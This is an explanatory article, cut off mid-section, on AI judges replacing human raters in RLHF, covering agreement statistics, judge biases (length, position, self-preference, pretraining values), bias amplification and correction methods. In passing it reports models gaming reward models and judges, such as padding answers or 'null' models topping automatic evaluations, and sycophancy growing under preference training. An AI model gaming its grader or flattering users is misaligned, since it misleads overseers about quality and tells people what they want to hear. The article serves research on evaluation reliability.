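# When AI judges disagree with human raters: value drift or improvement?

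## How AI judges replaced human raters, and what their disagreement means

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models, a job that developers used to give to human raters. Developers use AI judges to measure how well a finished model behaves and to produce the labels and scores, called AI feedback, that train the next model. AI feedback is cheap and fast to produce, but it often differs from what a person would have chosen.

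People interpret those differences in conflicting ways. One view is that an AI judge applies its own standard, and that training on its judgments moves models away from what people value. Another is that the judge mostly corrects labels that tired or inconsistent raters got wrong. A third is that many of the rated questions have no single right answer, so there is little for the judge to drift from or improve on.

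### From a rating to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, first put human ratings at the centre of chatbot training. OpenAI set out the usual recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and a version of GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
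2. The contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, and each pair gives a preference label, a record of which of two answers the rater preferred. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those labels.
3. The main model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the main model towards higher scores.

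The reward model gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number, $r(x,y)$. For a pair in which the rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two answers' scores therefore determines the probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one. That probability is 50% for a gap of 0, about 73% for a gap of 1, and about 95% for a gap of 3.

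In the third step, the reward model scores answers in place of the contractors, and training moves the main model toward whatever patterns the reward model found in the contractors' labels. The OpenAI team added a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model, because a model optimised hard against an imperfect score tends to produce answers that score well without being good.

Human preference labels were already a proxy before AI judges came into use. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, and the OpenAI researchers acknowledged that a labeller who only reads a request may misjudge what its author wanted.

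### Where the AI judge comes in

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, describes the switch to AI judges as replacing the probability that a human rater prefers one answer to another, $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, with an AI proxy, $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. This leaves open how closely the proxy matches human judgement and how its bias affects the learning that follows.

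The idea of replacing human raters with AI judges dates from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which replaced tens of thousands of human labels about harm with around ten written principles. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge answered a multiple-choice question about which answer in each pair better fit a given principle. Humans still labelled helpfulness, and the researchers trained one reward model on both sets of labels.

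A year later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels directly with human ones. The team had Google's PaLM 2 model explain which of two answers was better, then recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". Judges, especially small ones, tended to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained some models on these labels and others on human labels, and human evaluators compared the two. On summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred each 50% of the time. On conversations meant to be harmless, they rated 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback. The team also tried having the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. In summarisation, evaluators preferred this version 60% of the time over one that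 used a reward model built from the same small judge.

The technique has since spread beyond preference labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that shares its title with the survey, describes how it moved from pairwise comparison to evaluation and then to rubrics, which let developers reward answers in fields where no automatic check exists. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude itself uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the graders in OpenAI's reinforcement learning are language models that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward.

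Human raters are still part of the process. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of its crowd workers.

The main appeal of AI judges in evaluation is that they can assess far more responses than human raters can. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots flatter users, pretend to be human or encourage emotional dependence. It used about 91,000 verdicts, nearly all from Claude Opus 4.6. Human raters labelled 90 responses to check the judge, and 180 more in a second round. Relying on the remaining verdicts means assuming that the judge behaved as it did on those samples, so it matters a great deal how researchers measure its agreement with human raters.

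### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement, written $p_o$, is the share of items on which two parties give the same label. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate. If both parties use one label most of the time, they will often coincide by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The term $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two parties labelled independently, with each party using each label at its usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

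Suppose a judge and a human rater look at 100 chatbot replies. Each calls 90 of them safe and 10 unsafe, and they agree on 86. That sounds respectable. By chance alone, though, they would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ of the items, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.86-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.22$$

Agreement on unsafe replies was weaker than that percentage suggests. The judge and the rater both called only three replies unsafe, and they disagreed on 14 others, with each calling seven of those unsafe. The judge therefore missed seven of the ten replies the rater called unsafe. A judge that called every reply safe would reach 90% agreement, with a kappa of zero.

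If the two labels had been equally common, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. EUDAIMONIA reports a similar result, with the judge and the human raters agreeing on 86.7% of comparisons and a kappa of 0.71. On the conventional scale, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair". Two studies can therefore report nearly the same percentage agreement for very different judges.

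Correlation, another common statistic, can stay high even when a judge scores every answer slightly lower than people do, because the judge still ranks the answers in much the same way. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores 0.3 points below the human raters throughout. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. The team, based at NVIDIA, tested 54 AI judges on both measures. Thirty-six met the threshold for correlation, and 27 of those also agreed with people at least about as closely as people agree with one another.

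### Why other humans are the yardstick

No judge can match every rater when the raters contradict each other. Researchers therefore ask whether a judge agrees with a person about as well as a second person would.

In Judge's Verdict, three expert raters, chosen for their relevant knowledge, graded each of 1,994 answers against a correct answer supplied in advance. Their average kappa with one another was 0.801. Of the 27 judges that passed, 23 fell within the normal human range. The other four, which Han and colleagues called "super-consistent", agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another. But the best of the four scored only slightly higher, at 0.813, and the researchers measured the human spread from only three pairs of raters. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5-chat, at 0.720, fell short of the human range, while the much older Llama 3 70B was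 in the top group.

Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the super-consistent judges, but write that their benchmark cannot show which is correct. Such a judge may find the right answer more reliably than any single person does, or it may overlook distinctions that gave people good reason to disagree.

A judge can produce some of the effect without any insight into the disputed items. If two raters agree on 75% of yes-or-no items, a judge that sides with them when they agree and picks either side when they split will match each of them 87.5% of the time on average. This is because any verdict on a disputed item matches one of the two raters. EUDAIMONIA contains such a case. Two people agreed 75% of the time on whether a chatbot was using artificially human speech patterns, and the judge agreed with them 82.5% of the time.

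An average over a whole rubric can hide a rule on which the judge agrees with humans much less than they agree with one another. In the first EUDAIMONIA check, the judge agreed with humans 86.7% of the time, just under the 88.9% ($\kappa=0.76$) agreement between pairs of humans. Huang and colleagues then ran the second check with 20 responses for each of nine rules. Humans agreed with one another on 86.7% of these, and the judge agreed with them on 82.2% ($\kappa=0.65$). On the flattery rule, humans agreed with one another on 90% of responses, but the judge agreed with them on only 70%. Judges from OpenAI and Google each agreed with humans on 65%. Twenty responses is a small sample, and the raters belonged to the researchers' own group, but it seems unlikely that three judges from three companies fell short on the same rule by chance.

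Agreement between human raters, the standard for evaluating AI judges, varies with the task. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 computer science students to compare chatbot replies for "quality", a word they deliberately left open. The kappa between students was only about 0.40. Each student also scored the same replies one at a time, and the preferences implied by those scores matched the same student's direct choices in just 60% of cases. Few items were hard under both formats. A judge that is "as good as a human" at this task has therefore met a much lower standard than one that does as well as NVIDIA's experts.

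A judge's agreement with human raters is also only loosely tied to the quality of the model trained on its labels. The large judge used by Lee and colleagues matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, compared with an estimated 73–77% agreement between humans. (The 78% probably overstates the judge's agreement, since it comes only from pairs where the human rater was highly confident.) A far smaller judge matched on 62.7%. Yet when evaluators compared the resulting models with a baseline trained only to imitate example summaries, they preferred the model trained on the small judge's labels 68% of the time and the one trained on the large judge's labels 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, labels that matched human raters better did produce a clearly better model, though Lee and colleagues caution that the experiment compared only two models.

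### Three causes of disagreement

A disagreement between an AI judge and a human rater can come from random error, systematic bias, or a difference in values, and a kappa score doesn't distinguish among them.

Random error has no consistent direction. For example, a tired rater might click the first answer when she meant to choose the second, but she would choose the second if asked again the next morning. Averaging over many labels reduces this kind of error. Training a reward model has a similar effect, because nothing in the text of the answers predicts the mistake.

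Systematic bias pushes verdicts in one direction, so collecting more of them doesn't average it out. A judge might see two correct explanations of how a vaccine works, one in three sentences and one in three paragraphs, and pick the longer one nine times out of ten. The reward model can easily detect length, so it learns to score length, and the trained model grows wordy. The habit of favouring an answer for its position is easier to correct, because swapping the order reverses the bias and it cancels out across the two runs. Most biases can't be reversed this way. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may amplify a judge's biases, and they would keep carefully trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

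Human raters and AI judges can disagree over values even when both have read the replies carefully. Suppose a user asks what to do about a colleague who pads his expenses. One reply recommends talking to him privately before doing anything else, and the other recommends reporting him to management immediately. The rater chooses the private talk out of loyalty, while the judge chooses the report because it follows a written principle that puts honesty first. Neither has made a mistake. Researchers call this label variation when both readings are reasonable, and it occurs between two humans as readily as between a human and a machine.

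### Drift and improvement need a target

People must decide what a label is supposed to capture before they can say whether the AI judge or the human rater did better. That target might be a fact, the view a rater would hold after careful thought, or the values of the people an answer affects. A judge's verdict is an improvement when it is closer to the target than the human label it replaces. Value drift occurs when the judge's standard moves away from the values its feedback is meant to convey. A single odd verdict does not establish drift, because drift is a pattern across verdicts.

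When the target is a fact, researchers can settle the dispute. Experts or a careful second look can supply a reference label (the answer a study treats as correct), and a further review of the disputed items, called adjudication, can decide who was right. With the other two targets, someone first has to decide whose view counts.

The Constitutional AI project ran into this disagreement. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers, people hired online without special expertise, had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant had learned to give them. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that refused and explained why. Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. One reply changes the subject, and the other declines and explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. A crowdworker like those in the earlier work picks the first, while an AI judge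 applying a principle about open explanation picks the second. Repeated across a dataset, the judge's choice is drift if the target is what crowdworkers prefer, but an improvement if the target is the conduct the developers wanted. It is neither if the target is the neighbour's security, since neither reply helps the user get into the wifi.

Crowdworkers later judged the new assistant less harmful than the ones trained on human labels. But the developers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, and so had changed the standard for human raters as well as for the machine. Bai and colleagues described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo it.

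## The case that AI feedback moves models away from human values

Written principles supply only part of an AI judge's standard. The rest comes from whatever the judge learned before anyone gave it a principle, and the worry about value drift starts there. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, make the case most fully. They treat what human raters would choose as the truth, and an AI judge's label as a biased reading of it. With the support that other researchers have given it, the argument runs like this:

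1. Human ratings tie training to human values. A reward model may fit people's choices badly, but it is still an attempt to fit people's choices.
2. An AI judge's standard comes partly from other places: its pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text) and the rules its developer writes.
3. The judge's departures from human raters are therefore systematic, not random.
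4. Training amplifies systematic departures, so the finished model ends up further from human values than the labels were.

Xia and colleagues conclude that developers who treat AI labels as interchangeable with human ones risk misaligning their models. They write that mixing in a few human comparisons doesn't generally fix the problem and may even reinforce it. They accept AI feedback as long as there are enough human labels to correct it.

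### Errors that wash out and errors that grow

The claim about amplification depends on the difference between random error and systematic bias, which a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose a share $p$ of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and each label then flips by accident with probability $e$. A gets the label if the rater preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the rater preferred B and a flip did:

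$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e = e+(1-2e)p$$

If 70% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels flip at random, A still wins 62% of the labels. If 40% flip, A wins 54%. Random error weakens the preference but cannot reverse it while the flip rate $e$ is below one half, as the standard model of label noise assumes (see, for example, *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm*, 2025). However, detecting the preference takes more data. With 40% of labels flipped, A is only 4 points above an even split instead of 20, and detecting a lead one-fifth the size takes roughly 25 times as many labels.

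Experiments are consistent with this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, and reward learning followed the same trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomly corrupted a growing share of the training labels and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark on which guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels corrupted, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. It fell to about chance only when every label was random.

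Systematic bias, by contrast, can reverse a preference. If a short answer is better than a long one by 0.3 on the reward scale, people prefer it 57% of the time. But if an AI judge always adds 0.4 to the longer answer's score, the long answer comes out 0.1 ahead, and the judge picks it 52.5% of the time.

The next step of training makes the difference much larger. In the standard theory, a model trained on a reward $r$ gives each answer a probability proportional to

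$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high reward. The table assumes that the model started out writing the two answers equally often, that the reward model fits its labels exactly, and that $\beta$ is 10.

| Source of labels | Labels favouring the better, short answer | Short answers after training |
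|---|---|---|
| Human raters, no errors | 57.4% | 95% |
| Human raters, 20% of labels flipped at random | 54.5% | 86% |
| Human raters, 40% of labels flipped at random | 51.5% | 64% |
| AI judge with a 0.4 bonus for length | 47.5% | 27% |

The judge with the length bonus does more damage than flipping four labels in ten at random, even if it contradicts the error-free human labels on only about one pair in ten. A real model can also pad almost anything it writes, rather than choosing between two fixed answers. Padding raises the judge's score whenever it lowers quality by less than 0.4, so training pushes the model toward longer answers.

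The evidence from real training runs is weaker than the mathematical argument. The best-known possible example is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Some forms of it become stronger after preference training, possibly because the labels favour agreeable answers. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of this evidence is observational and often doesn't show whether the reward model, the optimisation algorithm or the combination of the two is responsible.

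### The known biases of AI judges

Amplification matters only if judges differ from human raters in a consistent direction. Xia and colleagues cite three well-documented biases: judges favour longer answers, answers in the first position, and answers from models similar to themselves. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists much the same biases. Some judges also tend to favour refusals.

Swapping the order of the answers addresses position bias but not length bias, which makes length bias more dangerous. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that random swaps make the errors from position bias equivalent to random flips, which weaken a preference without reversing it.

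*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) located directions in a judge's internal activity that correspond to its position and length biases, and used them to switch the biases off. It also warns that someone could steer the same directions the other way to strengthen the biases.

A developer can also bias a judge by accident. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), researchers placed worked examples in a judge's prompt and varied how many of them ended in acceptance. When most did, the judge accepted answers 20–30 percentage points more often than the human consensus. When the examples were skewed equally far towards rejection, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the consensus. The rejection result is weaker because it rests on one set of examples for each of two datasets. Still, the two skews did not have equal and opposite effects, and training a model on the lenient judge's scores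 would reward answers that people would have rejected.

Very crude exploits can work when the goal is to maximise a judge's score. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which "null" models, which give the same output whatever the question, achieved top win rates on automatic evaluations.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

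Self-preference is a judge's tendency to pick its own answer over another model's. It matters for drift because a developer may use a model to grade answers for that model's further training, as Anthropic does with Claude. If the model rewards answers that resemble its own writing, each round of training could reinforce its existing habits.

A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. Chen and colleagues tested this on maths problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programming tasks, where an answer key or a test program could show which answer was right. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model wrote which answer. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

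Much of the self-preference was justified. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When the largest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own maths answer in a pair with exactly one correct answer, it was right about 97% of the time. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the figure was about 95%. On the factual and programming tasks, the two models' figures ranged from 81% to 89%.

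Those percentages make strong models look like better judges than they are. A model that is right in 90% of such pairs would score 90% by voting for itself every time, without reading either answer. Cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right are more informative. Qwen2.5-72B still voted for itself in 86% of these on maths and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to vote for their own answer when it was wrong.

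Even that result can be explained without self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a better one, replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. They counted as self-preference only how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own losing answer.

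Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. A small Llama model gave its own wrong maths answers an average 31% chance of winning, compared with 36% for other models' wrong answers. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 was clearly more lenient towards other models' inferior summaries than towards its own.

The effect was more robust in large models, which are more likely to be used as judges. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong maths answers a 54% chance of winning, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers, though on only 20 problems. Llama 3.3 70B showed a 23-point gap on 58 factual questions. Some self-preference also remained in translation, instruction-following and truthfulness. On those tasks, other language models judged which answer was worse, so the study cannot rule out biases that those models share with the judge.

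Having the judge reason before it gives a verdict may not reliably reduce its preference for its own answers. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning first substantially reduced how often the judge chose its own wrong answers. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results, and some Qwen models favoured their own answers more.

The control shows that self-preference is a poor explanation for most of these errors, but in every one the judge still leaned towards an answer that the reference labels marked as worse. If the judge is guessing, the mistakes will average out over many training labels. But if it favours a confident tone that wrong answers tend to share, training will teach the model that tone. The self-preference studies don't establish which is more common.

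### Values inherited from pretraining

Length and self-preference are not values in the ordinary sense. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that pretraining affects what a model rewards. The researchers studied ten leading open reward models, each built on a version of Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score it gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

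To turn the scores into a measure of values, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (pursuing individual goals) and communion (forming and keeping relationships). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words such as "success" higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma group ranked communion words such as "friends" higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama group. One developer used the same preference data to train a reward model on each base, yet the Gemma version's top-scoring answers were variations of "Love" and the Llama version's were variations of "Freedom".

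The Llama and Gemma language models already showed the same split before anyone turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues compared every Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model, for a total of 21 pairs. In each pair, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally widened as the models got larger.

Preference data can narrow the gap, but only in large amounts. The team trained its own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the two moved closer for the first third of training and then stopped converging. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. The same amount did not close the gap between either of them and a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly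 after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

This supports the claim that a judge's standard comes partly from its pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the standard is moving away from human values. The study shows that Llama and Gemma differ from each other, but without a human baseline it doesn't show whether people asked the same questions would come out closer to "Love" or to "Freedom". Most of the evidence also concerns one-word answers, although earlier work by the same group found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones.

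The finding also complicates the contrast between human and AI feedback. Even a reward model trained entirely on human labels starts from a pretrained language model, which affects what it learns from them. AI feedback adds a second pretrained model, the judge, which shapes the labels before the reward model learns from them.

### Does preference training move values at all?

A biased judge can do little to a model's values if training on preferences hardly changes them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage of training at which a model's values take shape. They used prompts from people in 75 countries to write 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. At regular points during training, they collected five answers to each question, and GPT-4o classified each as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked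 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

The largest and fastest changes came early, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Each shift matched the most common stance in the dataset. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

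Preference training came next, and Bhatia and colleagues report that it changed little. They used two popular datasets: UltraFeedback, labeled by an AI judge, and a set of human comparisons from Anthropic. In both, the chosen and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Such data can teach a model to be wordy but contains little information about which side to take on abortion.

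Some of the changes were larger than "little" suggests. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer about climate change rose by 0.27 under one training method and 0.20 under another, compared with the 0.38 that counted as a large change in the earlier stage. Neutral answers also became less common under all three training methods, on all three topics for which the paper tabulates results.

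To find out whether the data or the training method was keeping the model's values from changing, the team then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The effect depended heavily on the method. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preference labels without a separate reward model, the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.53 when the supportive answer was always chosen. When the opposing answer was chosen, the model moved only partway towards opposing immigration. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model and penalises moving too far from the starting point, produced almost no change in either direction.

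Bhatia and colleagues' results limit the drift argument to fewer cases but do not refute it. A judge that scores long answers higher will probably make a model wordier without changing its politics much. A judge that applies a written principle to pairs of answers chosen because they differ on that principle, as in Constitutional AI, is much closer to the experiment in which values changed. If example answers set most of a model's values, a developer who takes those answers from another language model imports that model's values before any judge is used. Human raters at the preference stage would do little to prevent this kind of drift.

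### Correcting a biased judge with human labels

Xia and colleagues' remedy is to measure the judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it from the whole. The developer has a large set of answer pairs that only the AI judge has labelled, and a smaller set that people have labelled as well. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its labels. The corrected loss is

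$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large set}} - \big(L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{small set}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{small set}}\big)$$

The bracketed term estimates how much the loss changes when the judge's labels replace human ones. If the judge overrates long answers in the small set, subtracting it removes the same amount of credit for length throughout the large set.

People and the judge must label the same pairs, and those pairs must cover the kinds of answers in the large set. A sample with no long answers, for example, can't be used to measure how the judge treats length. If the two sets have different mixes of answers, the method gives more weight to the human-labelled pairs that resemble the large set, but errors in those weights reduce the benefit.

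The more often the judge disagrees with people, the more human labels are needed. The relevant term in the researchers' error bound scales with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement and $n$ is the number of human-labelled pairs. Other things equal, a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs needs a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 40%.

In tests, the correction recovered most of the performance lost to bad labels. On a summarisation task, a model trained on fully human-labelled data beat the reference summaries 80% of the time, according to GPT-4o-mini. The figure was 65% with corrupted labels and no correction, and 79% with the correction and human labels on only a fifth of the pairs. On chatbot dialogue, the figures were 68%, 55% and 67%, in the same order.

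These tests do not show that the method can remove the kind of bias the drift argument is about. To imitate an AI judge, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the human labels at random, which produces errors that favor no particular kind of answer. Even the model trained without the correction beat its starting point on both tasks, as expected from random flips at that rate. In a more realistic test, a small Qwen model with its own real biases supplied the AI labels, and the correction again helped, raising the win rate from 72% to 79%. But a larger Qwen model stood in for the human raters and also graded the results. *ABC-Align* (2026) presents a newer correction method and simulates AI labels with a consistent bias, but the simulated "answers" are lists of 20 random numbers.

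The correction also assumes that human ratings tie training to human values. The formula treats every gap between judge and rater as the judge's bias, so it removes the judge's improvements along with its mistakes. Raters' careless mistakes mostly add noise to the estimate, but a bias that raters share is more serious. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how working conditions can shift raters' preferences in a consistent direction, and how a reward model would learn that shift just as it learns a judge's. In one of the paper's illustrations, the share of raters' choices that favour one of two answers rises from 50% to 53%. Under the same training pressure as in the table above, a model that started out writing the two answers equally often would end up writing the favoured one 77% of the time.

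## The case that AI feedback corrects careless and inconsistent raters

Xia and colleagues' correction treats the rater as right whenever the judge and the rater disagree. The opposite argument takes the rater's considered view as the target, because her label can be an imperfect record of it. A rater near the end of a long batch may skim, forget part of the instructions, or not know enough tax law to see that the more fluent answer is wrong. The form may also make her pick a winner when she thinks both answers are bad. A language model has learned from the writing and choices of a great many people, and it can apply their common patterns to every pair without getting tired. If it does, a judge's label that contradicts hers will often be closer to the choice she would have made with more time or knowledge.

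Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, defend a version of this argument. They write that language models avoid fatigue, don't misinterpret guidelines as people do, and sometimes outperform crowdworkers. But they also warn that models can amplify biases and may struggle with tasks that need context or expertise, so they want researchers to justify each replacement of human raters with a model. Their test compares a model with at least three human raters on 50 to 100 items. It estimates how often the model's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen rater's, for example because it is closer to the majority. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed. This count is lenient because the researchers also tried four ways of prompting, which gave each dataset many chances to produce a pass. The result suggests that researchers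 can often find a suitable judge, but it doesn't show that a typical model would be suitable.

### How a copy can outperform the original

A model can learn to judge from people and then judge better than they do. Psychologists showed how this can happen long before there were language models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each clinician had rated 861 patients using only the patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that clinician's ratings. Each formula was a model of one clinician's judgment, built without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

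When Goldberg then checked the clinicians and the formulas against the diagnoses, 25 of the 29 formulas (86%) were more accurate than the clinician they copied. The margins were small. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula's predictions. The result also held for new patients, since formulas built from only a tenth of the cases and tested on the rest were more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

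Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead him to rate identical profiles differently, while a formula gives the same scores the same rating every time. An equation from earlier research on judgement shows what the copy gains and loses:

$$r_{\text{clinician}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e$$

The two $r$ values are the correlations with the true diagnosis. $G$ measures how well the clinician's weights match the best possible weights, and $R_e$ measures how well those best weights predict the diagnosis. $R_s$ measures how closely the clinician follows his own formula. $C$ is above zero if his departures from the formula reflect something real about the patients.

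For the typical clinician, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. Perfect consistency adds $0.68 \times 0.46 \times (1-0.77)$, or about 0.072, to his accuracy. The formula also discards whatever he noticed that a weighted sum can't express, which lowers accuracy by about 0.046, so the net gain is just under 0.03. The clinicians' departures from their own rules were therefore mostly, but not entirely, noise.

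Later studies found the same effect in many other settings. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 52 judgement tasks from 35 studies. In 42 of them, a formula built from a person's own judgements beat that person. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, with 0.12 for formulas that copied novices and 0.03 for those that copied experts, although the researchers did not find clear evidence that expertise made the difference. Students who guessed runners' marathon times from short profiles were much less accurate than formulas built from their guesses, while weather forecasters were as accurate as the formulas built from their forecasts.

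Kaufmann and Wittmann's results are least helpful for the kind of question preference labels usually address. In tasks where a person's opinion served as the right answer, such as one physician's view of how ill a patient was, the average gain was only 0.03. With just four such tasks, the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.25.

Unlike most AI judges, each of Goldberg's formulas learned from the person it replaced, much as a reward model learns from its raters' labels. An AI judge's weights usually come from elsewhere, including its pretraining and its developer's written principles, so its $G$ could be much lower. That loss may be tolerable, since *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* presents evidence that a formula can beat clinical intuition even when its weights are guessed or all equal. However, that evidence concerns numerical outcomes,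 such as students' grades, and numerical predictors, and nobody has reduced the quality of a chatbot's answer to a short list of scores.

### The arithmetic of majority votes

Asking several people is another way to remove random error. Suppose that three raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

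$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

With five raters, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting helps only because each rater is right more than half the time. If each were right 45% of the time, a majority of five would be right 41% of the time.

Pooling also helped with Goldberg's clinicians. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical clinician or the typical formula. A formula built from this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula could remove little more, and it still discarded some real insight. But pooling takes a lot of work, since every clinician has to rate every patient.

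A reward model gets much of the benefit of a majority vote without several people labelling the same pair, because random mistakes weaken a preference but don't reverse it. If three-quarters of the labels favour polite answers over curt ones, the reward model scores the polite answer higher every time, and a majority vote among very many raters would also choose it.

An AI judge could do the same if its training had taught it what most people prefer. In this example, it would then disagree with a quarter of the labels. Those disagreements would be corrections if the dissenting raters had made mistakes, but if they really preferred curt answers, the judge would be overruling their preferences.

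### How many labels are mistakes?

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used disagreements between language models and existing dataset labels to look for labeling mistakes. Each of the four datasets labels whether a text, such as a summary, is factually consistent with its source. Four language models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, judged 160 examples from each dataset, and the researchers averaged the models' answers over four prompts. Whenever the models contradicted the original label, two of the researchers reviewed the example as experts, without seeing the label or the models' answer.

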